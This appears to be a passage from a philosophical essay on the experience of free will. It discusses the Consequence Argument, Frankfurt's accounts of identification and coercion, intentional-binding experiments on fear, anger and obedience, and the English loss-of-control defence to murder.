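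1. Nobody has any choice about whether P is true.
2. Nobody has any choice about the fact that if P is true, then Q is true.
3. So nobody has any choice about whether Q is true.

In the Consequence Argument, P describes the remote past and Q describes something a person does today. Van Inwagen applies a version of the rule, restricted to one person at one moment, to a man called Nightingale, who is anxiously waiting for a phone call. When the phone rings, Nightingale has no choice about badly wanting to answer and having no desire not to. Van Inwagen thinks Nightingale also has no choice about the fact that if he wants this so badly, he will answer. So he has no choice about answering, even if determinism is false.

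Van Inwagen gives parallel arguments about acts a person considers morally indefensible and acts that seem the obvious thing to do. This leaves three kinds of occasion, all rare in his view, on which people can do otherwise. They may have to choose between equally attractive things, like the donkey in the old story between two identical piles of hay. Duty or long-term policy may conflict with what they want now. Or they may have to choose between values they cannot compare, such as those of two careers.

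Fischer and Ravizza reply that incompatibilists don't have to accept the rule. They can argue directly that nobody can act in such a way that the past or the laws of nature would have been different. That argument rules out leeway in a determined world but implies nothing about Nightingale's case. Fischer and Ravizza also point out that if people are responsible only when they could have done otherwise, and they rarely could have, it is hard to see how they can be responsible for most of what they do.

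Van Inwagen's second step is also doubtful. Even if Nightingale is certain to answer the phone, he may still have the power to let it ring. Nida-Rümelin said much the same about Anton and the drowning boy. But if van Inwagen is right, the feeling of leeway is misleading far more often than even most libertarians suppose, because people surely feel that they *could* ignore a ringing phone.

Nahmias thinks that philosophers find strong leeway important because they have in mind what he calls *close calls*, choices in which a person has finished deliberating and still does not know what she really wants. She may be torn between working on a paper and going dancing, or between keeping a taxi and giving it up to an elderly man. Since her reasons have not settled the matter, she wants to be able to go either way. But if her reasons *have* settled it, a real chance of doing something else would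 give her less control, because it would be a chance of doing what she does not want to do.

Nahmias asks us to imagine a *confident agent*, who never faces a close call. She doesn't know in advance what she will do. She considers her options as carefully as anyone, and can feel the attraction of the ones she rejects. But her deliberation always ends in a clear answer, and she always acts on it. Libertarians who think free will requires close calls have to say she lacks it. He finds this implausible, since she seems to have more of what people want from free will than they have themselves.

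Robert Kane, one of the libertarians Nahmias criticises, could answer that she may have acquired her settled values through close calls earlier in life. Nahmias rules this out by stipulating that she has never had a close call. An incompatibilist might then suspect that whatever gave her such convenient values really controls her choices. This is a fair worry, but it concerns where her values came from, and it would be just as pressing if she were often undecided.

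Nahmias quotes William James, who described both confident and torn decisions in 1890. When the arguments gradually settle in favour of one option and we adopt it without effort, James wrote, we have "a perfect sense of being free". When neither option wins and we grow tired of waiting, we may find ourselves acting almost automatically, "as if by spontaneous discharge of our nerves". On this description, a torn choice involves a strong feeling of leeway but a weak feeling of being the source, and a confident choice involves the reverse.

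Nahmias thinks close calls can make people feel especially responsible because, when the reasons were balanced, it seems to them that they themselves must have made the difference. His description and James's may fit different people or different moments. James may be describing how it feels to settle on one option, and Nahmias what people conclude when they think about it.

### Which decisions feel freest

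Lau, Hiemisch and Baumeister (2015), in *The experience of freedom in decisions*, used six experiments to compare two explanations of why some decisions feel freer than others. In the "process model", which they based mainly on philosophers' ideas about free will, the feeling depends on how a person reaches the decision, while in the "outcome model" it depends on whether the decision brings or promises something good.

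The results strongly favoured the outcome model. People felt freer choosing between two equally good options than between two equally bad ones. They also felt freer when the decision was easy. Uncertainty, conflicting reasons, greater complexity, more options, more effort and the chance to put off the decision generally made no difference or made people feel less free.

These findings support James's remark about confident choices and count against any suggestion that people feel freest when they are torn. They do not directly affect the claims of Campbell and van Inwagen, who were writing about when people are free, not when they feel free. The findings are also compatible with the view that some uncertainty is necessary. Even when the choice was easy, participants presumably did not know for certain what they would choose until they chose, so making a decision harder added to existing uncertainty.

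It is less clear what people meant when they said how free they felt. Someone choosing between two unpleasant tasks can do either one, and the choice is as much hers as a choice between two treats. If she says she feels less free, she may mean that she would rather not have to choose. This is an ordinary meaning of "free", but it is neither leeway nor source, and determinism does not threaten it. Researchers could separate these meanings by asking people, after easy choices and after choices they were torn over, whether they had felt able to take the other option and whether the decision had felt like their own. If James is right, the two answers should change in opposite directions between easy choices and torn ones.

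## Intense anger and feeling powerless while uncertain

People can also be uncertain what they will do and not feel free at all. Harry Frankfurt's essay *Identification and Externality* describes a man whose temper erupts for no clear reason, and who says afterwards that he was not himself. Suppose, adding to Frankfurt's story, that during the rage the man does not know what he will do next. He is standing in his kitchen holding a plate, and for all he knows, he might throw it, scream at his brother, burst into tears or walk out of the house. Nobody is holding him and his body works normally, but he feels powerless to affect which of these he does.

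The man in the kitchen does not know what he will do, yet he does not feel free, so feeling free must involve something besides uncertainty. The example does not show that people can feel free without any uncertainty. It is also consistent with Kapitan's and Yudkowsky's fuller accounts, because both require a person to think that her actions depend on her choices, and the man does not think his do.

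A defender of the simple claim might say that the angry man has the wrong kind of uncertainty. He is wondering what his rage will make him do, much as he might wonder what a stranger will do, whereas a person making a decision is uncertain about what she will decide. This reply is sensible, but it gives up the simple claim, because the defender then has to explain how deciding differs from watching.

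A better objection is that angry people may never feel uncertain and powerless at the same time. *I just lost it! Fear and anger reduce the sense of agency* (Christensen, Di Costa and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research suggesting that strong negative emotion tends to focus people on a single action and make them consider alternatives less. If rage usually works like this, most furious people have only one action in mind, and the simple claim correctly predicts that they won't feel free. The example therefore needs evidence that people can feel both uncertain and powerless at once.

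### Being too predictable and being unpredictable to oneself

A little of this evidence comes from a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *How would not having free will feel to you?*. One contributor wrote that the absence of free will described their past eight years or so well. They would decide to do something and then wait to see whether it happened, knowing that other people would shout if it didn't. The contributor was describing inaction, not anger, but felt the same combination of powerlessness and uncertainty as in the kitchen.

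Most of the others were imagining what it would be like to lack free will, and they disagreed. One thought it would feel like being able to predict one's own actions with certainty. Another replied that people do this all the time, such as when they expect to buy groceries on the way home. A third said the opposite, that someone who could not predict their own actions would lack free will, or would not really have a will at all. Others compared it to sleep paralysis, or to when a video game takes over the controls and turns the player's head. Several said it would feel exactly as things feel now.

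One contributor would feel unfree if they discovered that randomness played a large role in their thinking, so that they sometimes gave "different outputs for the same inputs". This is close to what Searle says people feel when they act freely, that they could be doing something else with all other conditions the same. Another contributor explained that, in Searle's view, people experience a gap between their reasons and their actions because the reasons don't seem enough to cause the actions. Lacking free will should then feel like having no gap, but the person who started the discussion pointed out that in one first-hand report, the feeling of lacking free will came from too large a gap.

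People who fear being predictable and people who fear being unpredictable may both be worried that their judgement makes no difference to what they do. If a woman knows for certain that she will throw a plate, whatever she concludes about throwing it, her thinking is useless to her. It would be just as useless if she concluded that she should put the plate down and still could not tell whether she would.

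This is only one interpretation of what the contributors wrote. They were also a small, self-selected group, and some had read Yudkowsky on free will.

### What the angry man has lost

The contributor who waited to see whether anything would happen seems to have lacked what Pereboom calls deliberative efficacy, since deciding to do something did not reliably lead to doing it. The same may be true of the man in the kitchen. He may think clearly that he ought to put the plate down, but he doesn't expect this thought to have any effect. He is like the man with two doors, except that the obstacle is his own anger.

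But people don't always feel powerless when they act against their judgement. Someone who stays up watching television while thinking that she should go to bed usually feels that she could turn it off. The angry man feels that he couldn't act on his judgement even if he tried hard. If we include this feeling in the loss of deliberative efficacy, that loss explains his powerlessness well, and also why being uncertain doesn't make him feel less powerless.

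Frankfurt is more interested in whether the rage belongs to the man. In a passage from the same essay, quoted in Scanlon's *Reasons and Passions* (2002), he compares passions with bodily movements. If a man's arm jerks in a spasm, the movement is his in the sense that it is nobody else's, but we do not think of it as something he did. Frankfurt thinks that some events in a person's mind likewise "have their moving principles outside of him". The rage would be one of these if the man is passive towards it.

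For Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own if the person wants to be moved by it. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but does not want the craving to move him to take it. Gary Watson's paper *Free Agency* (1975) suggests a different explanation. Watson describes a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees nothing good in hitting his opponent, not even a good outweighed by the consequences. For Watson, the desire is alien because it is unconnected to what the player values.

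Watson also objected that Frankfurt had not explained why a desire about one's desires should represent the person, since it is only another desire. Peeters recounts this objection and Frankfurt's response in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Frankfurt had said that a person makes a desire his own by committing himself to it decisively, but he later conceded that this idea was "terribly obscure".

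Both versions explain why the man says he was not himself, but they explain less well why he felt powerless, because disowning a desire and losing control can occur separately. The squash player may disown his desire to hit his opponent with his racquet and still easily restrain himself. Frankfurt's other addict, whom Scanlon also discusses, is happy to be moved by his craving, but he would take the drug even if he weren't. Similarly, a man who thinks his brother deserves every word may still feel carried away by his anger.

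There is also reason to doubt the angry man when he disowns his rage. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, suspects that Frankfurt's picture of the self appeals to us partly because it shows us as we would like to be. In that picture, a person who has made up his mind can treat an unwanted desire as an "outlaw" that he opposes but that is no longer part of him. Velleman compares this with Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Velleman thinks the patient became ill because he repressed the hatred, not simply because he had both feelings. The man in the kitchen might similarly be refusing to admit how angry he is with his brother.

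Scanlon gives a moral reason not to let the man disown his anger too easily. He thinks an attitude can count in the moral assessment of a person even if they reject it and never act on it. If small slights regularly strike the man as reasons for violence, his brother has good reason to care about that. It would matter less if the outburst happened only once and came from nowhere, as it seems to in Frankfurt's story.

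Velleman's *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement, but the conversation ends in a quarrel. The man later realises that his grievances had hardened into a decision to end the friendship and had made his words so hurtful. He could say, "It was my resentment speaking not I", a line that Hornsby repeats in *Agency and Alienation*. His desires and beliefs caused what he said, which is all the standard theory of action requires, but Velleman thinks the man himself played no part. Velleman concludes that full agency requires a further motive to play the person's role, a desire to act in accordance with reasons.

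Velleman's theory of epistemic freedom also fits the man in the kitchen well. Unlike Nadia in the ice cream shop, he cannot settle what he will do by predicting it. If he tells himself "I'm going to put this plate down", he may find that he has thrown it. So on Velleman's theory he has little or no epistemic freedom, and not knowing what he will do should not make him feel free.

Hornsby thinks that the standard theory creates the problem of the missing person by describing an action only as a series of events inside someone. On her view, an agent is simply a human being who does things, and someone who raises her arm intentionally is exercising her capacity to raise it. People with anarchic hand syndrome do not exercise such a capacity when the hand moves against their will. The angry man presumably does exercise his capacity to throw the plate, since he grips it, aims it and lets go. So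 he does play a part in the act, although it may feel to him as if he doesn't.

### Calm and furious acts in a determined world

The next morning, the man sweeps up the pieces and wonders whether to phone his brother and apologise. He feels that he could phone or not, and that it is up to him. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature fix whether he phones just as firmly as they fixed the throw, even though the two feel very different to him. If he felt powerless about the throw because he sensed that earlier events determined it, he should feel powerless about the phone call too.

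If the difference he felt reflects anything, it must therefore reflect something else, most obviously whether what he does depends on what he concludes. In the morning, he would have put off the call if he had decided that his brother was probably still asleep. During the rage, it seemed to him that no conclusion would have stopped him. This difference can exist in a determined world because it concerns how the causes work, not whether they leave more than one outcome possible.

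The man would have felt just as powerless if indeterminism were true and a chance event in his brain had settled whether he threw the plate or walked out. He would have had leeway in the strong sense, because either could have happened with everything before it exactly the same. Most libertarians would accept this result, since they never thought that chance by itself made anyone free. But it means that people don't feel free simply because more than one future is physically possible.

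A libertarian could still say that the felt difference reflects whether an action is determined, because rage determines what people do and calm reflection does not. But that claim would need independent evidence, and the man would feel the same contrast even if the claim were false.

Incompatibilists have a better reply. They can grant that the feeling of freedom comes and goes with the power of judgement, because this leaves open what the feeling presents when it is there. On Chalmers's theory of colour, the difference between how ripe and unripe tomatoes look tracks a real difference in their skins, even if tomatoes lack the simple colours they seem to have. Similarly, the man may feel in the morning that nothing has settled whether he will phone. That feeling would be false in a determined world, even if he has it only when his judgement is working.

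This reply is correct, so compatibilists can't win the argument with this example alone. They can still conclude that people could tell when they are in control and when they are losing it even if determinism is true. The example also corrects a common misconception about determinism. People who imagine that life in a determined world would be like constant rage, in which they were unable to control what they do by using their judgement, are making what Nadelhoffer and colleagues call the bypassing mistake.

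### Fear and anger in the laboratory

Christensen and colleagues tested whether fear and anger reduce the sense of agency. They used intentional binding, despite the doubts about what it measures, and measured only how far the reported time of the key press moved towards the tone. Sixty women took part, 20 in each of three experiments.

In the first two experiments, the women had electrodes on their left hands and performed some blocks of trials under the word "threat" and others under the word "safe". They could receive a painful shock at any time in a threat block. They received five in each threat block, mostly near the start, but the researchers analysed only the trials without shocks, when the women were just expecting one. In the first experiment, the shocks came with the key press. In the second, they came with the tone so that they would not draw attention to the moment of pressing.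 The safe blocks in the second experiment also included pulses that the women could barely feel.

In the third experiment, the researchers promised the women a bonus of £2.50 for reacting quickly whenever the screen changed colour. A beep would mean they had been fast enough, and a buzz would mean they had lost 25 pence. The program always produced the buzz, however fast they were. In the comparison blocks, they did the same task with no feedback and no money at stake.

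| Experiment | Emotion | Average rating of the emotion, from −3 to +3 | Binding, compared with the neutral blocks | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fear of shocks | 1.15 | Lower | 0.049 |
| 2 | Fear of shocks, revised method | 0.8 (−2.85 in safe blocks) | Lower, but not significantly | 0.065 |
| 3 | Anger at the rigged test | 0.8 (0.1 in comparison blocks) | Lower | 0.040 |

By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05, which means that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the emotion had no effect. Two of these results are just below that threshold and one is just above it. All three point in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring. But the researchers had planned for a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations, and the published statistics imply effects of between 0.4 and 0.5. An experiment with 20 people detects a real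 effect of that size only about half the time.

The order of the blocks may also have mattered. In a supplement, Christensen and colleagues report that in the first experiment, binding fell clearly among the ten women who began with a threat block, but hardly at all among the ten who began with a safe one. They then began every session of the other two experiments with the emotional condition. If binding changes as people get used to the task, that fixed order could account for part of the difference.

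The anger result is harder to interpret than the fear results. The women rated the anger blocks 0.8, which is barely on the angry side of the scale, and the comparison blocks 0.1. The researchers had also replaced six women who reported some fear and two who said they did not care about the bonus. The women in the final sample reacted to the colour change in 597 milliseconds on average in the anger blocks and 2,297 milliseconds in the comparison blocks. They were evidently watching the screen much more closely when money was at stake, and this could have affected their timing judgements even without anger. However, their judgements varied by about the same amount in both conditions, which suggests that they were paying similar attention to the clock.

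The rigged test may have reduced the sense of agency more directly, by teaching the women that their efforts made no difference. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation*, a review by Kaiser, Buciuman and colleagues (2021), gives this idea some support. It describes two studies in which people showed *more* binding just after negative feedback, apparently because they were trying harder to control their actions. Unlike the women with the buzzer, people in those studies could learn from their mistakes. If this explains the difference in results, the third experiment was about helplessness as much as anger.

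Arousal alone probably doesn't explain why binding fell. Christensen and colleagues cite two studies, by Wen and colleagues (2015) and Minohara and colleagues (2016), which found that arousal from colours or physical effort strengthens the sense of agency. Fear and anger also involve high arousal, so they might have been expected to strengthen it too. The researchers had thought that anger might do so because it makes people want to act, and in the supplement they describe the result as "contrary to our predictions". They suggest that people in a negative state distance themselves from the effects of their actions.

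Later evidence on this suggestion was mixed. Kaiser and colleagues reviewed the research two years later and found few studies of how mood affects the sense of agency. Some found that good moods increase binding and bad moods reduce it, but a study that put people through a standard stress test found no effect on how much agency they reported. Kaiser and colleagues add that binding can change for reasons unrelated to agency, such as attention and how predictable the tone is.

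Even if the results are sound, we can learn little from them about the man in the kitchen. Christensen and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, or ask the women whether they knew what they would do next or how much in control they felt. Each woman had one key and only had to choose when to press it. The experiments give some reason to think that people link their actions less closely to the effects when they are afraid or annoyed, but they do not test whether a person in a rage feels powerless, or whether uncertainty makes the feeling worse.

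### Loss of control in English law

Christensen and colleagues chose fear and anger because of a defence to murder in English law. Under section 54 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, a killer is guilty of manslaughter and not murder if three conditions hold:

1. The killing resulted from the killer's loss of self-control.
2. The loss of self-control had a "qualifying trigger". This can be fear of serious violence, or something extremely grave that someone said or did and that gave the killer a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged.
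3. Someone of the same age and sex, with a normal degree of tolerance and self-restraint, might have reacted in a similar way in the same circumstances.

The defence does not cover people who acted from a considered desire for revenge. If there is enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution has to disprove it.

The first condition is that the killer actually lost self-control, rather than only feeling that they had. In Jewell (2014), the Court of Appeal took this to mean losing the ability to act in accordance with considered judgement, or losing normal powers of reasoning. This is close to a loss of deliberative efficacy, and a person can be wrong about whether it has happened to them.

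Suppose the man in the kitchen threw four cheap plates but put his grandmother's dish on the shelf, and stopped when a neighbour rang the doorbell. He may honestly say he could not help himself, but his judgement about what was worth keeping and what the neighbour should see still affected what he did. People make the opposite mistake at least as often, since many drunk people feel in full control of a car. A defendant also describes the experience after the event, when memory may have changed it, and has a strong reason to claim a loss of control. Christensen and colleagues mention this motive as a reason for courts not to rely on such reports alone.

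In Christensen and colleagues' experiments, binding fell when the women were afraid or annoyed, yet they still pressed the key when they chose to, and the researchers assume that the women were fully aware of what they were doing. If binding measures the sense of agency, this is a small example of that sense weakening while control stays intact. In the supplement, the researchers call their findings "broadly consistent" with the legal idea that strong emotion can reduce the sense of agency. This modest claim supports the defence less than it may seem to, because jurors have to decide about actual control rather than the feeling of it. The researchers also warn that feeling less responsible does not necessarily make a person less responsible. They add that courts might reasonably expect adults to manage their anger before it reaches that point, for instance by walking away.

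Jurors can apply section 54 without knowing whether determinism is true. If determinism by itself meant that nobody had self-control, every killer would meet the first condition, including one who had planned the killing for months. The condition is useful only because some killers can act on their judgement when they kill and others cannot, and that difference can exist in a determined world. Incompatibilists may accept the distinction and still deny that either kind of killer deserves punishment if determinism is true.

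If Frankfurt's man had killed his brother, a jury would have to reject the defence, even if he had completely lost control and they believed everything he said about feeling powerless. His temper erupted for no clear reason, so there was no qualifying trigger.

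## Orders and threats that leave a choice but not a feeling of freedom

A robber points a gun at a woman and demands her money or her life. Unlike the man in the kitchen, she thinks clearly. She considers running, sees that the street is empty, judges that her purse isn't worth dying for and hands it over. For a few seconds she didn't know what she would do, and she then acted on her own judgement, yet she will probably say afterwards that she had no choice. People say much the same about following orders, most notoriously the Nuremberg defendants who claimed they had only obeyed them. Because researchers can't threaten to kill people, they study orders in their experiments instead.

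### Shocks by choice and under orders

In the 1960s Stanley Milgram found that many people would obey an experimenter's order to give a stranger electric shocks they believed were dangerous. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram concluded that people who obey hand over their agency to the person in charge, but people who obeyed might also say this to avoid blame. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, used real harm and a less direct measure of the sense of agency.

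Sixty female students worked in pairs, taking turns as "agent" and "victim". On each trial the agent pressed one of two keys. One key earned her 5 pence and harmed the victim, and the other did neither. In some pairs the victim lost 5 pence, and in others she received a painful shock that made her hand twitch. For 60 trials the agent chose freely while the experimenter looked elsewhere. For another 60 the experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press on each trial. Two further conditions involved no money or harm. In one, the agent pressed a key whenever she liked, and in the other, the experimenter pushed her finger down.

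A tone followed each key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the agent estimated the delay. A shorter estimate means more intentional binding, the disputed indirect measure of the sense of agency. The women estimated an average of 370 milliseconds after free choices and 437 after orders. The difference was similar for money and shocks. It also didn't depend significantly on whether the agent had just done harm, so guilt is unlikely to explain the difference.

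In a second experiment, with shocks only, the researchers recorded the brain activity of 20 women. The average estimates were 366 milliseconds after free choices and 424.5 after orders. The N1, an early brain response to a sound, was also weaker under orders (−8.15 microvolts, against −10.70), although the tone was the same. Afterwards the women rated how responsible they had felt:

| Condition | Average responsibility |
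|---|---|
| Choosing freely whether to give a shock | 87% |
| Pressing a key with nothing at stake | 56% |
| Giving or withholding a shock under orders | 35% |
| Experimenter pushing the finger down | 18% |

Caspar and colleagues suggest that people who obey may experience their actions as closer to passive movements than to fully voluntary ones, noting that the estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those when the experimenter pushed the agent's finger. But a test on so few people could easily miss a difference, and the women felt about twice as responsible under orders as during these passive movements. The N1 also doesn't quite fit, because it was weaker under orders than during the passive movements. Having someone stand over them and talk may have affected how the women processed the tone.

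Another weakness of the first experiment was that the free trials always came before the orders, so that the agents would not copy the experimenter's pattern when they chose. Their estimates could therefore have grown longer because they were tired or bored.

### Later experiments

Later studies suggest that the sequence of trials is an unlikely explanation. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, varied the sequence and had a third participant, the "commander", give the orders. Agents again estimated longer delays when they obeyed (487 milliseconds) than when they chose freely (437). Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*, also varied the sequence. They used an online game with recorded instructions, in which people took money from a sham participant. The 42 people they analysed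 showed a smaller effect, estimating 370 milliseconds under orders and 348 when free. The researchers did not check whether people believed the victim was real.

Caspar and her colleagues had suggested that orders reduce the sense of agency because they leave fewer options. *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency* (Barlas and Obhi, 2013) had found the most binding when people could choose among seven buttons, less with three and least with one. But *Intentional action and limitation of personal autonomy* (Antusch, Custers and colleagues, 2021) reported three experiments in which people had full, partial or no say over which key to press and when. Binding was moderate to strong in all three, and the restrictions had no detectable effect on it, though people did feel less in control when they had less say.

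Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) found the same split in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, which tested 25 agents in a brain scanner. The agents felt far less responsible under orders, but their binding did not change. This study played spoken instructions in both conditions, with "You can decide" on the free trials, which removed one difference between obeying and choosing. That can't fully explain the unchanged binding, because people who did the same task outside the scanner still showed a small effect. The researchers suspect that orders had less force when the experimenter was in another room.

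| Study | Estimated delay under orders, compared with free choice | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues (2016), second experiment | 58.5 ms longer | Responsibility fell from 87% to 35% |
| Caspar and colleagues (2018), agents | 50 ms longer | Responsibility fell from 89% to 41% |
| Caspar and colleagues (2021), in the scanner | no significant difference | Responsibility fell by 63% |
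| Caspar and colleagues (2021), outside the scanner | 16 ms longer | Responsibility fell by 62% |
| Akyüz and colleagues (2024) | 21 ms longer | Felt autonomy fell from 6.0 to 2.5 |

People's reports changed greatly in every study, while binding changed by varying amounts or not at all, perhaps because the measures are about different things. Caspar and colleagues give the example of riding an unfamiliar bicycle, when you know you are causing its movements but feel little control over them. The commanders in the 2018 study felt responsible without causing the movement. They rated their responsibility at 81.5%, but their estimates of the delay were almost the same whether they gave the orders or only watched. An agent under orders may be in the opposite position, fully in control of her finger but thinking that most of the blame belongs to the person who told her to move it. Her low rating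 could then be a reasonable moral judgement rather than a description of how pressing the key felt.

### Soldiers and people who refuse

Soldiers follow orders as part of their job, so they might experience them differently from civilians. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared Belgian civilians, first-year officer cadets, senior cadets with about five years' training, and privates. Orders reduced binding in the civilians and the senior cadets, but not in the first-year cadets or the privates. The first-year cadets had less binding than civilians even when they chose freely, as if they experienced their own choices somewhat like orders. It made no difference whether a uniformed officer or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

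The researchers suggest that training people to obey weakens the sense of agency and that training officers to be accountable restores it. This is possible, but they compared different people rather than following the same people through training. The brain measure also did not match the binding results. Orders reduced the N1 in junior cadets, whose binding had not changed, but not in senior cadets, whose binding had changed. *Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025) again found less binding under orders, but no reliable differences between civilians and officer cadets in the accompanying brain activity.

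In most of these studies hardly anyone disobeyed, so researchers began to tell people explicitly that they could. The evidence from binding is inconsistent on whether people who refuse to harm someone feel especially strongly that the action was their own. *When the brain says "No!"* found no clear difference in binding between obeying and disobeying. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, found that officer cadets refused less often than civilians, and showed a weaker sense of agency when they did refuse to give a shock. Le and Caspar, in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, found more binding when people refused to give shocks than when they gave them, but only among those who identified less with the experimenter.

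These experiments show that people could disobey the orders. Ghent University's *The brains of genocide perpetrators and rescuers analysed* (2026) describes a study of Rwandans who had taken part in the 1994 genocide, stood by or rescued people during it. An experimenter told them to take money from someone, and more than half disobeyed. Former perpetrators were more likely to obey and felt less responsible.

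### What a threat adds to an order

An order relies on authority, while a threat attaches a penalty to refusing. The two often go together, but a robber makes threats without having authority, and the experimenters gave orders without attaching a penalty. Caspar and colleagues say that coercion in the strict sense means force or the threat of force, which would be unethical to test. Most of their volunteers may have followed the instructions quite willingly. In a study by Akyüz and her colleagues, people felt less autonomous under orders but did not find the forced trials significantly more unpleasant or more of a struggle. Such studies are not good evidence of how it feels to be threatened with a gun.

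Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* discusses a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do this in ordinary circumstances, but any sensible person would do it to save himself and his crew. Aristotle calls such actions "mixed" and thinks they are more like voluntary actions than involuntary ones. The captain chooses to throw the cargo away at the time he does it, the movement of his limbs begins in him, and he has the power not to do it. If the wind had carried his ship off course, he would have contributed nothing.

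Suppose the captain hesitates because the storm might pass. He deliberates without knowing what he will decide, then acts on his own judgement. If he still says "I was forced to do it", he can't mean that he felt like a passenger in his own body. He also doesn't mean that somebody made him do it, since a storm has no intentions. The robbed woman can say that the robber made her do it, and she may feel angry or humiliated in a way that the captain does not.

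Aristotle also mentions a tyrant who holds a man's parents and children and threatens to harm them unless he obeys an order to do something shameful. Aristotle thinks we sometimes pardon people who give in to such pressure, but that a person should die rather than commit certain acts. That demand is fair only if the person is able to refuse.

### Frankfurt on coercion

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Coercion and Moral Responsibility* (1973) sets a high standard for coercion. People often comply with a threat just because doing so is sensible. If a colleague threatens to sulk all afternoon unless you lend him your umbrella, you may lend it, but he has hardly coerced you. Frankfurt thinks that a threat takes away a person's responsibility only if she cannot resist her desire to avoid the penalty. The desire must also move her against her will, so that she would overcome it if she could. She is then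 like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, except that another person has put her in that position.

A threat may also have no effect on what someone does. In his 1969 paper on alternative possibilities, Frankfurt imagines a man who has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty for not doing it. If he goes ahead for his original reasons, the threat has not coerced him, however frightening it was.

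Frankfurt describes a man at a fork in the road who goes right because someone on the hillside threatens to start an avalanche if he goes left. In a second version, nobody is on the hillside, but the man can see that an avalanche will crush him if he goes left. Only another person can *coerce* him, but Frankfurt thinks he acts just as freely, or unfreely, in both cases. His view supports treating the captain and the robbed woman together.

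Frankfurt's account works better for a victim who is too terrified to refuse than for the woman who keeps her head. If she could have refused but thought it foolish, Frankfurt would have to say that the robber did not coerce her in the sense that removes responsibility. Most people would say that he plainly did, and that this is why nobody blames her for giving him the money. A defender of Frankfurt could reply that she needs no excuse, because giving up money to save one's life is the right thing to do. That explains why we don't blame her, but not why she feels forced.

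### What the robber takes away

The robber might make the woman feel forced by removing her alternatives, her *acceptable* alternatives, or her ability to act from motives she accepts.

A robber who threatens to kill a woman unless she hands over her purse does not remove all her alternatives, since she could refuse, and some people do. He removes the option she would have liked best, keeping both her purse and her life. But people often lose attractive options without feeling forced, as when a restaurant has run out of their favourite dish and they order something else.

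More plausibly, she feels forced because every alternative to handing over the purse is terrible, and the same is true of the captain. But terrible alternatives can't be enough by themselves to make someone feel forced. Luther presumably found recanting unacceptable, yet he seems to have felt that his refusal was fully his own. Every alternative was also terrible when Capes grabbed his child near the road, but a parent would hardly complain of being forced to do that.

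Frankfurt's appeal to motives may not explain the difference. Luther wanted to be moved by his conscience, but the captain may be equally happy to be moved by concern for his crew, and the woman is unlikely to wish she cared less about staying alive. They object to the situation that made them act on these motives and lose something they wanted to keep. So people probably feel forced when they have no acceptable alternative to doing something they would otherwise strongly prefer not to do. This can be true of the woman whether or not determinism is true.

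### Stories about free and unfree actions

In *Free Will in Everyday Life* (2011), Tyler Stillman, Roy Baumeister and Alfred Mele asked people to write about something they had done, either of their own free will or not. Independent coders then judged what the stories contained. Stories about free actions more often involved reaching a goal, thinking consciously and deliberating, behaving morally and getting a good result. The researchers conclude that ordinary people think of free will as a way of controlling what they do.

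Most of this fits the robbery, which has a bad outcome and serves somebody else's goal. Deliberation fits less well, since the woman held at gunpoint deliberated too. It may be typical of free actions without being enough to make an action free. The stories are also memories, and people like to take credit for what went well and find excuses for what didn't. This could explain some of the link between freedom and good results, although Lau, Hiemisch and Baumeister found a similar link when they studied decisions.

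The method can only detect features that differ between the two kinds of story. If the writers assumed that nothing had determined any of their actions, free or unfree, they would have had no reason to mention this in either kind. So we can't infer from their silence that they thought freedom was compatible with determinism.

### The argument from ordinary contrasts

Many compatibilists nevertheless rely on the way people distinguish free actions from unfree ones. A. J. Ayer argued in 1954 that the opposite of freedom is constraint, not causation. Suppose the woman gives £50 to a friend on Monday and £50 to the robber on Tuesday. The argument is roughly:

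1. Competent speakers say that she acted freely on Monday and not on Tuesday.
2. If determinism is true, it is true of both days, so it can't be the difference they have noticed.
3. The difference is that somebody threatened her on Tuesday.
4. So in ordinary talk, "freely" marks the absence of coercion and similar obstacles, not the absence of determinism.

As Deery and Nahmias explain, Terence Horgan extends the argument by pointing out that people competently distinguish free actions from those done at gunpoint or because of an irresistible addiction. He thinks that, other things being equal, we should prefer compatibilism because it makes these judgements correct even if determinism is true.

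Incompatibilists can accept everything up to the third step and reply that being uncoerced may be necessary for freedom without being enough. Firefighters who say the air in a house is now safe to breathe usually mean that the smoke has gone. They don't mention oxygen, though it is also necessary, because there is nearly always enough of it. Similarly, people who take indeterminism for granted would mention only the conditions that vary from one action to another.

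This reply shows that the fourth step does not follow, because a contrast between two actions reveals how they differ and leaves out whatever both need. But the reply doesn't show that freedom requires indeterminism. We know that people need oxygen because they suffocate without it, and incompatibilists need a comparable reason to think that freedom requires indeterminism. The Consequence Argument is meant to provide one, but compatibilists dispute it. Until incompatibilists have such a reason, Horgan's preference for the theory that makes ordinary judgements true is reasonable, though weaker than Ayer's argument was meant to be.

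The robbery is also a problem for anyone who equates feeling free with feeling able to do otherwise. With the gun in front of her, the woman may feel vividly that she could refuse, even with her fear and everything else exactly the same. Searle could say that this is the experience he described, yet she does not feel free. If so, people can have the feeling of strong leeway on both Monday and Tuesday, and comparing the two days won't show whether they have it.
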